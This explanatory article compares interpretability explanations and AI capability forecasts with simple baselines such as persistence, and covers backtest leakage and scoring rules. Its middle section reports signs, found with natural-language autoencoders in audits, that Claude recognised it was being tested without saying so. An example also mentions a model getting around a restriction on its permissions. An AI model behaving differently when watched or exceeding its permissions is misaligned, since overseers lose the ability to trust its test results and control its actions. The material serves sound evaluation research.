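# Whether interpretability explanations and capability forecasts beat simple baselines on prospective tests

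## Explanations, forecasts and the simple rules they compete with

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by examining its inner workings. Capability forecasting tries to predict what AI models will be able to do, including models that nobody has built yet. The methods have little in common, but both can mislead, because a fluent explanation of a model's behaviour may be wrong and a curve that fits all past progress may miss the next point. One remedy is to use both to make predictions and compare these with the predictions of a *baseline*, a simple rule that a more complex method must beat to justify its complexity.

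### What an interpretability method produces

The models in question are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and write text in reply. Between input and output, the model turns words into long lists of numbers called *activations*. These numbers carry the information the model has extracted from the text so far, but people can't read them directly. Interpretability methods turn them into something readable.

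A *probe* does this for one property at a time. It is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, for instance, the researcher records activations while the model processes true and false statements, then fits the classifier to separate the two groups. The trained probe can then score new statements. The researcher must know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it.

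A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning, such as a language or a tone of voice. Training does not supply these meanings, so a person or another model must work them out from the passages that activate each feature most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that this step is sometimes difficult and that the set of features can have unpredictable gaps.

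Some newer methods produce answers in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and follow them with an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In one test, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word from the activations.

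*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. An oracle that does this is only an indirect way of reading the prompt, which anyone could read directly. Questions about the sentiment of a film review have this problem, but the secret word test doesn't, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

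A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in words without waiting for a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

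FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all activations. Always answering with the average would score 0, and a perfect rebuild would score 1. The NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. The method therefore beats a trivial rule at predicting the activation, but the score doesn't show that the description is true or that it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), lists wrong descriptions as the most important limitation. One description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text.

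### What a capability forecast produces

A capability forecast gives a number or probability for a future date or model. The number is usually based on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they get nearly everything right. A *capability index* avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It infers the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and a model earns a higher value by doing well on the harder ones. The value is hard to interpret on its own, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

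The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours or can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

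These measurements become forecasts when someone extrapolates from them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. If the seven-month rate holds, a horizon of two hours today will be four hours seven months from now. Checking that forecast is difficult because it requires a test suite with tasks long enough to measure the later horizon. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by May it was marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

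A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (its error at predicting text) or its task performance from the model's size, its training data or the computation used to train it, rather than from dates. Developers can fit it on small, cheap models and use it to estimate how a large one will perform. An *expert survey* asks researchers or experienced forecasters for a date, a score or a probability.

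### Why prediction tests both

Researchers can test a forecast by waiting for the outcome. Explanations are harder to test, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown and so nobody can check an explanation against them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that a good explanation still makes it possible to predict what the model will do when its input changes. Suppose that Gemma, a language model from Google, makes a coding error, and the proposed explanation is that misleading parameter names caused it. Then renaming the parameters should prevent the error. A researcher can rename them, run the model thirty times and count how often the error recurs. *Simulatability* is the general term for how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

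An interpretability claim can imply a prediction even when it doesn't look like one. For example, a developer may want to know how a model regarded its own action when it got around a restriction on its permissions, and the explanation may be that "it viewed this as legitimate". Karvonen and colleagues accept that such readings can have value, but say this one is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would have respected the restriction if it had not viewed the action as legitimate. That is a prediction about an untested case, and it can be false.

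A stronger argument is that a tool may be useful for suggesting where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. That discovery holds whether or not NLAs predict anything better than a baseline does. It would still be useful to know whether someone with only the transcripts would have found the same data.

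The question for both fields, then, is this: given the same information, does the complex method predict unseen outcomes better than a trivial rule?

"The same information" means that the rule may use whatever the method's user could see anyway. For an interpretability tool, the natural baseline is an observer who reads the transcript but has no access to activations. This baseline is "trivial" because of its limited access, though the observer may be a powerful language model. For a forecast, the baseline may be a straight line through past values or *persistence*, the rule that the next value will equal the last one observed. "Unseen" means at least a *held-out test*, on cases kept back while researchers built the method, and at best a *prospective test*, in which they fix the method and its predictions before anyone involved knows the outcome. "Better" means a *predictive gain*, a reduction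 in prediction error relative to a named baseline on the same cases.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's count

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case of a sophisticated predictor losing to persistence. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from web searches, what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, publishes the official figures for each week on the following Friday. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained a linear model on data from 2003 to 2007. Its estimates for 2007 to 2008 had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

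*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's flu model missed the swine flu of 2009, which broke out outside the usual winter season. Google raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more revisions, Google shut the service down in 2015.

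Katsikopoulos and his co-authors compared Google Flu Trends' entire record, from March 2007 to August 2015, with a rule that has no parameters to fit and predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu will equal last week's. The table gives each predictor's mean absolute error in percentage points. The first figure for predicting zero comes from *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt in Behavioral Scientist from a book by Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the co-authors.

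| Prediction for this week | Error, final CDC counts | Error, first-release counts |
|---|---|---|
| No flu visits at all | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| Same as a year earlier | 0.73 | not reported |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Same as last week | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Google's model has a predictive gain of about 1.4 points over predicting zero, but a loss of 0.18 points against persistence, which repeats last week's value. A gain therefore means little without a named baseline. Simple rules also vary in accuracy. Repeating last year's value is as simple as repeating last week's, but it did far worse than Google's model.

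The CDC revises its counts for weeks after it first publishes them, so the persistence baseline in the middle column uses numbers that nobody had at the time. For a fairer comparison, the right-hand column uses first-release counts for the weeks where they exist. This reduces the lead from 0.18 to 0.15 points.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the search model's loss to its training on years when flu peaked in winter, and to people who searched for flu out of curiosity after seeing the news. Neither problem affects a forecast based on last week's count. They also cite a review by Green and Armstrong (2015) of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting models, in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average. Gigerenzer's group studies and promotes simple rules, so the general case for simplicity calls for some caution, but the flu result rests on public counts and archived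 predictions.

The searches were still useful, since a method can lose to a simple rule on its own and yet improve that rule when the two are combined. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, stress that its developers proposed it as a supplement to official counts. They corrected its estimates with a model that also used the official rates of the preceding three weeks, which cut its mean squared error by 44% overall. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard time-series model then improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two of the locations they studied. This was a *backtest*, which replays the past and gives the method only data from before each cut-off. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding search data to past flu levels reduced out-of-sample error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on the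 length of the training period.

### What depends on the answer

AI developers already use interpretability readings as evidence about safety. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety released with the model, Anthropic describes using activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

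In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of NLA descriptions that the model thought it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, which would make good test results less reassuring. But test prompts also tend to read differently from real conversations, so a tool that only detected surface features of the text could produce a similar pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect this kind of awareness, but acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check it against.

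A comparison with someone who reads only the transcript would help separate the two possibilities. According to *Would This Change Your Answer?*, most case studies in system cards do not include this comparison, so readers generally cannot tell how much evidence the tools added.

Capability forecasts matter largely for timing, because laboratories and governments that plan around them have to decide how early to have safeguards, rules and computing capacity in place. Small differences between trend lines compound quickly. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, while one that doubles twice as fast grows more than a hundredfold. Planners choosing between those lines need to know how well each forecasting method has predicted later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by fitting eight candidate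 curves, including a straight line, to the earlier part of a record and scoring them on the rest.

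## What makes a test prospective

A predictive gain is weak evidence for a method if a bad method could also have scored well on the test cases. The method may have memorised the cases or learned a quirk they share, and in a test on past events it may have had access to the answers. Some kinds of test catch more of these problems than others.

### Five grades of test

The weakest test is *fit to data already seen*, which measures how well a method reproduces the cases its builders used to develop it. It rules out methods too crude to describe even those cases, such as a straight line through data that plainly curve, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points can pass through every point exactly, even if the points are random, and will usually miss the next one.

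In a *random held-out split*, researchers shuffle the cases and set some aside before they build the method. Memorisation no longer helps, but both parts come from the same source and share its quirks. If the false statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the true ones, a probe for truth could learn to respond to length, and it would score just as well on the held-out statements.

*Held-out data of a different kind* can expose that mistake. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early handwriting-recognition competition in which census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. But a test like this catches only the differences the researchers included, so a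 system that performs well on both groups may still fail on doctors' handwriting.

A *backtest* splits the record at a cut-off date, so it exposes a method that relies on conditions that changed later in the record, even if nobody anticipated the change. For Google's flu model, a test that ran into 2009 would have exposed the dependence on winter peaks. A backtest doesn't stop researchers from using knowledge of the future, because the outcomes are already public when they design it.

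In a *registered prediction*, researchers record the method, the prediction and the scoring rule before the outcome exists, so nobody can leak the outcome or tune the method to it. The drawback is that they have to wait for the outcome. Forecasters can also still score well by luck, especially when many outcomes share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting American politics for 2025 in September 2024. Many of the answers depend on the presidential election, so a forecaster who treats one result as certain has a better chance of an outstanding score than one who reports honest probabilities. Forecasters can also copy the odds from a prediction market and match its accuracy with no skill of their own.

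The grades rank how well a test is protected against error, but a well-protected test can still be easy to pass. For example, anyone can register the prediction that flu will be rare next July. Registered predictions should therefore be compared with a baseline, just like any others.

### What a random split hides

Thomas, Block and Goldblum's main subject is how much time matters when researchers evaluate language models. They began by training separate small models, of 411 million parameters each, on web text from single years. They then tested each model on every year and calculated its excess loss:

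ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Excess loss is L(s, t) minus L(t, t), the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. The subtraction removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the training and test years. It was also greater when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older.

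A random split hides this because shuffling puts documents from every year into both the training and test sets. Each test document then has training documents from its own year and the years on either side, so the score is a fair estimate for more text from the same archive. In use, however, a model is applied to text written after its training, which is harder than handling earlier text.

The same problem affects benchmark scores, which usually pool questions from many dates. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated items, including patents, court opinions and biomedical abstracts. They scored each model on each dataset by year and, for ten of the datasets, by month, then tried to predict each score from the earlier ones. The historical mean represents the usual practice of pooling all dates. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with a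 separate column for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems for which they used published results.

| Prediction of the next score | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

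Persistence had about a third less error than the historical mean on yearly scores and a fifth less on monthly ones. On monthly scores, every time-series method beat persistence. Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, did best, with 23% less error than persistence. Exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent values, did nearly as well, so much of the improvement probably comes from averaging out monthly noise. On yearly scores, only Chronos-2 beat persistence, by 3%, and no method beat it on LiveCodeBench.

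A lower error did not always lead to better decisions. On monthly scores, persistence was worse than the historical mean at picking which model would do best next, because it mostly reduced errors common to all 19 models, which don't affect their ranking. On yearly scores, persistence picked better than the historical mean. In one dataset of paper titles, the historical mean chose the same Llama model in all 11 test years, although a Qwen model was best in 10 of them.

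These results come from testing fixed models on newer material, so they don't show that persistence forecasts the next generation of models well. The study is also a backtest. Many of the test items predate the models' training cut-offs, and a model may score well on older items because it has seen them. When Thomas and colleagues used only the LiveCodeBench months after each model's cut-off, persistence still beat the historical mean, by 39% instead of 45%.

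### How backtests leak the future

Backtests are most vulnerable when the forecaster is a language model. Paleka and colleagues show that even the choice of questions can reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects old forecasting questions that now have answers, including one from 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have an answer in 2025 only if she has already died. A forecaster that knows the date of the test can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way because they had resolved early.

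Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which researchers could verify every possible answer at the time of the test.

Search results can also leak later information into a backtest. Many forecasting systems look up news before they answer, and in a backtest the researcher limits the search to pages dated before the cut-off. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The ranking reflected later interest, even if the pages themselves were old.

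In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-limited Google searches return later information. They ran searches for 393 resolved questions and had a language model grade the pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. For example, a database of missile tests still had its 2017 publication date, although its owners had added launches up to 2023.

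El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a language model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily. The researchers chose these questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, so leaks would improve the score less in an average backtest.

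In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoid the problem by saving search results while questions are still open and replaying them later. They also repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with date filters on. With the search service Tavily, a model scored 0.224 using the saved pages and 0.137 using the later ones. With another service, Exa, the later results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions.

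Training data can also leak answers, because a model may have learned about events after its published cut-off date. Developers publish that date as a guide for users, and it may not cover data added late in training. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

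Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, document a case in which a leak inflated a published result, something Paleka and colleagues did not prove. The leak came from revised data rather than a language model's memory. Google researchers had reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions with 11% less error than the CDC's combined forecast from many teams. But ERA's forecasts used the final counts, while the teams had worked in real time with counts that the CDC later revised. When Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by the size of the revision, they found that ERA and the combined forecast were equally accurate where the latest count had changed by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower where it had changed by more than 25%.

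The following season, a revised version of ERA submitted forecasts in real time and ranked first on the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. The leak made the original backtest useless as evidence of an advantage, but it didn't show that the approach was bad.

### Three hard cases

Some tests come close to being prospective without clearly meeting the condition that nobody involved knows the outcome in advance.

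A test can be prospective even if the outcome has already happened, as long as nobody has measured it. For example, a model might estimate a week's flu visits after they have taken place but before anyone has counted them. This estimate is as safe from leaks as a forecast of next week's visits. If someone already knows the answer and hides it from the predictor, the test is held-out rather than prospective. In an auditing game, for instance, investigators look for a behaviour that the organisers trained into a model. The organisers could choose a behaviour that suits a particular tool, or give a hint in the instructions. The test is stronger if the people who know the answers neither choose the cases nor talk to the investigators. One journal's policy, *Preregistration categories*, addresses the same problem by having authors declare how much they already know about existing data. An editor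 then decides which level of preregistration the study qualifies for.

A test is not prospective if the predictor was trained on text written after the cut-off, even unintentionally. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore what it learned from later text doesn't help, because language models can't reliably judge the date of what they know.

Researchers often check for memorised answers by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its training cut-off. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that scores alone cannot separate memorisation from the legitimate advantage of knowing more about events close to the end of training. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cut-offs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions,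 a pattern usually taken as evidence of memorisation. They probably did better because they knew more about events close to the end of their training.

They also show that a little memory goes a long way. Let p be the honest forecast and y the outcome, and suppose that memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score falls by:

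(p − y)² − (1 − w)²(p − y)² = w(2 − w)(p − y)²

If w is one half, the model gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The benefit is greatest where the honest forecast was furthest from the outcome, so leaks can hide a model's worst errors. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but with the outcomes removed for one copy. The copy that saw the outcomes had no advantage on questions without such documents, but its advantage rose to 0.063 in Brier score with 64 documents per question. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

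A clean comparison model can help estimate the size of a leak, but it is simpler to use only events from after the tested model's release. Paleka and colleagues give the release date as a strict limit on what the model's training can contain.

A test of a forecast is not prospective if the analyst chose the form of the curve after seeing the trend change, even if she fitted the curve only to earlier data. Suppose that progress on some measure sped up in 2024. In 2026 an analyst fits an accelerating curve to data up to 2023 and finds that it predicts the later data better than a straight line does. She chose an accelerating curve because she had already seen the later data. If progress had slowed, she would have chosen a curve that flattens, and it would also have beaten the straight line.

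Philosophers call this *accommodation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long dispute over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. However that dispute ends, the analyst's backtest is flawed. Her knowledge of the test data could influence her choice of curve, so the test could hardly have gone against her. Epoch AI's comparison of eight candidate curves may have the same problem, since the candidates were chosen after most of the data was available. To make her test prospective, the analyst can publish the curve with its fitted values now and score it on data from 2027.

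### Prospective tests of explanations

A test of an explanation is prospective if researchers record the prediction before they run the model on an input it has never received. They can produce a new outcome this way in minutes, whereas a forecaster has to wait for one.

In the earlier example, misleading parameter names supposedly caused a coding error. To test this prospectively, the researcher writes down the explanation, prepares a version of the prompt with clearer names and records how often the error should now occur, perhaps in 10% of runs instead of 80%. An observer who has seen only the transcript also records a prediction for the new prompt. The researcher runs the model on that prompt only after both predictions are recorded. If the researcher tries several changes first and writes the explanation afterwards, the explanation has been fitted to those results, so only further changes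 can test it.

Leaks are possible here too, because whoever chooses the new inputs may already know which changes affect the model, and a language model that makes the predictions may have trained on the other model's outputs. The test can also have the same weakness as a random split. A hundred new prompts written to the same template are prospective if the predictions come first, but success on them shows only that the explanation works for that template. A harder test would use inputs unlike any that the explanation's author had seen, such as code in another language or a task where misleading names appear in a different role.

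## Choosing the baseline and measuring the gain

Even a prospective test is only as hard to pass as its baseline, and researchers usually have several baselines to choose from.

### Baselines for forecasts

The *historical mean* predicts that the next value will equal the average of all past values. It suits quantities that fluctuate around a fixed level. When a quantity keeps rising, as the best AI benchmark scores usually do, the mean falls far behind and almost any method beats it. Persistence uses only the latest value, so it lags by a single step. A *straight-line trend* extends a line fitted to past values, which allows for growth. If a quantity grows by a constant factor, as the time horizon has, the line should be fitted to the logarithms of the values.

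Each of these baselines is usually stronger than the one before, but noise can change the order. It did so in the monthly scores that Thomas and colleagues forecast, where the straight line beat persistence. Persistence also becomes less accurate the further ahead it forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, with related models grouped together, its mean error was 8.2 percentage points at one month and 18.7 at twelve months, so a twelve-month forecast should be compared with twelve-month persistence.

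Some forecasts only need to rank options. A developer choosing between two training datasets can train one small model on each and predict that the better dataset at small scale will also be better at large scale. This baseline, *ranking by one small experiment*, involves no curve fitting. Fitting a scaling law requires training more models, so its predictions have to be right more often than this baseline's to justify the extra work. Guessing gets half of such choices right, but simple rankings can do far better. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all past web text with models trained on the last five years of it. The approach that did better on the latest year's text also did better on the next year's in 97% of cases. Their study tested a ranking over time rather than across scales, but it shows that a simple ranking can leave little room for improvement.

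### Baselines for explanations

Explanations compete with a longer list of baselines, which the table puts roughly in order from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | How it predicts a model's yes/no behaviour on a new input |
|---|---|
| Base rate | Gives every input the same probability, equal to the share of "yes" among past cases |
| Majority answer | Gives every input the most common past answer |
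| Nearest similar input | Copies the model's answer to the most similar input on record |
| Polling a similar model | Runs a related model on the new input and copies its answer |
| Well-tuned probe | Applies a classifier fitted to activations from labelled cases |
| Prompted language model | Asks a language model for a prediction, with a short instruction |
| Strong transcript reader | Gives a powerful language model the whole transcript and room to reason |

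The majority answer uses the same information as the base rate but gives a single prediction instead of a probability. Both can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model refuses 10% of requests, always predicting "no refusal" is right 90% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues prevent this by balancing their test claims so that half are true.

Predicting a model's answer from its answers to similar inputs is a strong baseline only if the record contains similar inputs. In *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, Ho compared this baseline with predicting from other models' answers, using yes/no questions about a model's character, such as whether it would say that kindness to others is important. For all models but one, the model's own answers to similar questions were the better predictor, even when the closest matches were excluded. Ho then put "Hitler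 mode:" in front of each question. For most models, answers to the ordinary questions were poor predictors of the new answers, while different models' answers mostly became more alike.

A prompted language model can also be weaker than its place in the table suggests. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They tried to predict which problems would show a drop in a model's confidence in the right answer when that detail changed. A language model prompted without examples did no better than chance. A classifier fitted to the model's uncertainty about its next token (a word or part of a word) did much better.

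### Random controls

Another comparison replaces the learned part of a method with random values and leaves everything else unchanged. If the score barely falls, the learned part contributed little to it. Researchers apply this control to SAEs by randomising the features.

One baseline for a probe is the same procedure run on a random network. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trains probes to recognise the category of a passage from the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model, and repeats the procedure on a random model. It treats a better score on the real model as proof that the probes read true representations. That conclusion is too strong, because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites earlier work in which random encoders supported high accuracy. A better score on the real model shows that its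 training helped, but a classifier that reads the text might do just as well as the probes.

*Represented but misread* (2026) checks its probing procedure for leaks by rerunning all of it with shuffled labels. No probe should beat chance on these labels, so a high score would reveal a leak. The paper also compares its probes with four text baselines, because the shuffled-label test cannot show whether the text alone would have been enough to predict the real labels.

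A written explanation needs a different control, since random words would be too easy to beat. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaces a model's explanation of its own answer with another model's explanation of the same answer. If both help an observer equally, the benefit comes from sensible reasoning about the question rather than from any information the first model has about itself.

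### Scoring the predictions

For numbers such as benchmark results, a common score is the *mean absolute error*:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is the outcome and n is the number of cases. An MAE of 2 on a benchmark means that the predictions miss by 2 points on average.

For probabilities of yes/no outcomes, researchers often average the Brier score over all cases:

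Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, use it to compare language models with human forecasters on future events. They chose a score that is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by giving their honest probability. To see why, suppose an event has probability q and the forecast is p. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

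The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second term remains even then, and it equals the score from always forecasting the base rate. That score is 0.25 if half the cases are positive and 0.09 if a tenth are. A Brier score of 0.09 would therefore be excellent on the first set of cases but no better than the baseline on the second.

The *log score* is also strictly proper, but punishes confident mistakes more severely:

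Log score = −(1/n) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower log score is better, and always answering 50% gives a log score of 0.69. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. A forecast of 0.1% would barely raise the Brier score but would raise the log score to 6.9.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a predictor ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score, s⁺, than a randomly chosen negative one, s⁻, with ties counting half:

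AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUROC measures how well forecasts rank cases, scoring 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Halving every probability leaves AUROC unchanged, even if the forecasts are now far too low. It therefore suits a monitor that sends the riskiest cases to a person for review, but it is a poor guide for anyone who needs accurate probabilities.

*Skill* expresses predictive gain as a fraction of the baseline's error:

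skill = 1 − (error of method / error of baseline)

A skill of 0 means no gain, 1 means no error, and a negative value means the baseline did better. Google Flu Trends had a skill of 0.79 against predicting no flu visits and −0.90 against persistence. The formula works for MAE, the Brier score and the log score, all of which are 0 for a perfect forecast. For AUROC, researchers usually report the difference from the baseline instead.

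### How the baseline decides the verdict

Suppose researchers test an interpretability tool on yes/no claims about a model's behaviour, half of them true. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Predictor | Brier score | Skill against base rate | Skill against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.250 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Transcript reader | 0.180 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Reader with tool | 0.178 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

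The reader's predictions without the tool already have 0.070 less error than the base rate, and the tool increases this improvement only to 0.072. The researchers could still truthfully report that predictions made with the tool have 29% less error than the base rate.

A low skill can also mean that there was little left to gain. If the best possible score on these claims were 0.175, the tool would have closed 40% of the gap between the reader and perfection. Garg builds this idea into a measure for probes. The *floor* is the score that simple inputs can achieve, the *ceiling* is the score that the full input allows, and the gap between them is the *headroom*:

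share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the share of headroom on small models trained to combine the results of simulated studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The probes looked for a quantity that the models needed to reach their answer. When the models were given a different kind of data, the share of headroom went from 0.78 to 0.82, so they were still using the information available. The new data were less informative, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe score, measured as the share of variance explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would have suggested that the models had stopped working the quantity out. Skill against the floor would also have fallen, from 0.64 to 0.34, because it treats a perfect score as achievable.

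The ceiling is rarely known outside simulations. Karvonen and colleagues could not calculate one because some prompt changes may have effects that nobody can predict without running them. A floor is easier to estimate. Garg used the input text to estimate floors for four influential studies, which had claimed to find representations of geography, Othello board positions, whether a statement is true, and users' demographic traits inside language models. Some of the claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

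### Comparing errors on the same cases

A method can appear to beat a baseline only because it faced easier cases. If forecasters can choose their questions, the one who skips the hard ones gets a better average. Karger and colleagues therefore require every language model to answer every question. They replace any missing answer with the crowd's current forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and with 50% on the rest. When Thomas and colleagues compared old and recent scores as predictors, they similarly used only the months for which they had all the scores.

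Even when both predictors answer everything, comparing two averages wastes information. Some cases are hard for everyone, and that variation can hide a small difference between the predictors. Subtracting the errors case by case removes it. If e(B) and e(M) are the baseline's and the method's errors on a case, the gain is the average of e(B) − e(M), and the variance of that difference is:

Var(e(B)) + Var(e(M)) − 2 Cov(e(B), e(M))

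The covariance is large when both predictors make large errors on the same cases. Suppose each predictor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 across cases and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between the errors then has a standard deviation of 0.06. If the predictors were tested on separate sets of cases, that standard deviation would be 0.28, more than four times as large.

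Mishra and colleagues use a *paired bootstrap* for this. They draw a random sample of problems, with repeats allowed, score both predictors on it and record the difference between their scores. After 10,000 draws, the spread of the differences shows how much the result depends on which problems happened to be in the test. They draw all four versions of a problem together, because versions that differ in one detail are not independent.

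### Replacing a baseline or adding to it

A method can replace a baseline, by predicting better alone, or add to it, by improving the prediction when the two are combined. *Conditional probing* (2021) expresses both in terms of the log score. Let L(B) be the score of a predictor that uses the baseline's information, L(M) the score of one that uses the method's, and L(B, M) the score of one that uses both:

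replacement value = L(B) − L(M)

added value = L(B) − L(B, M)

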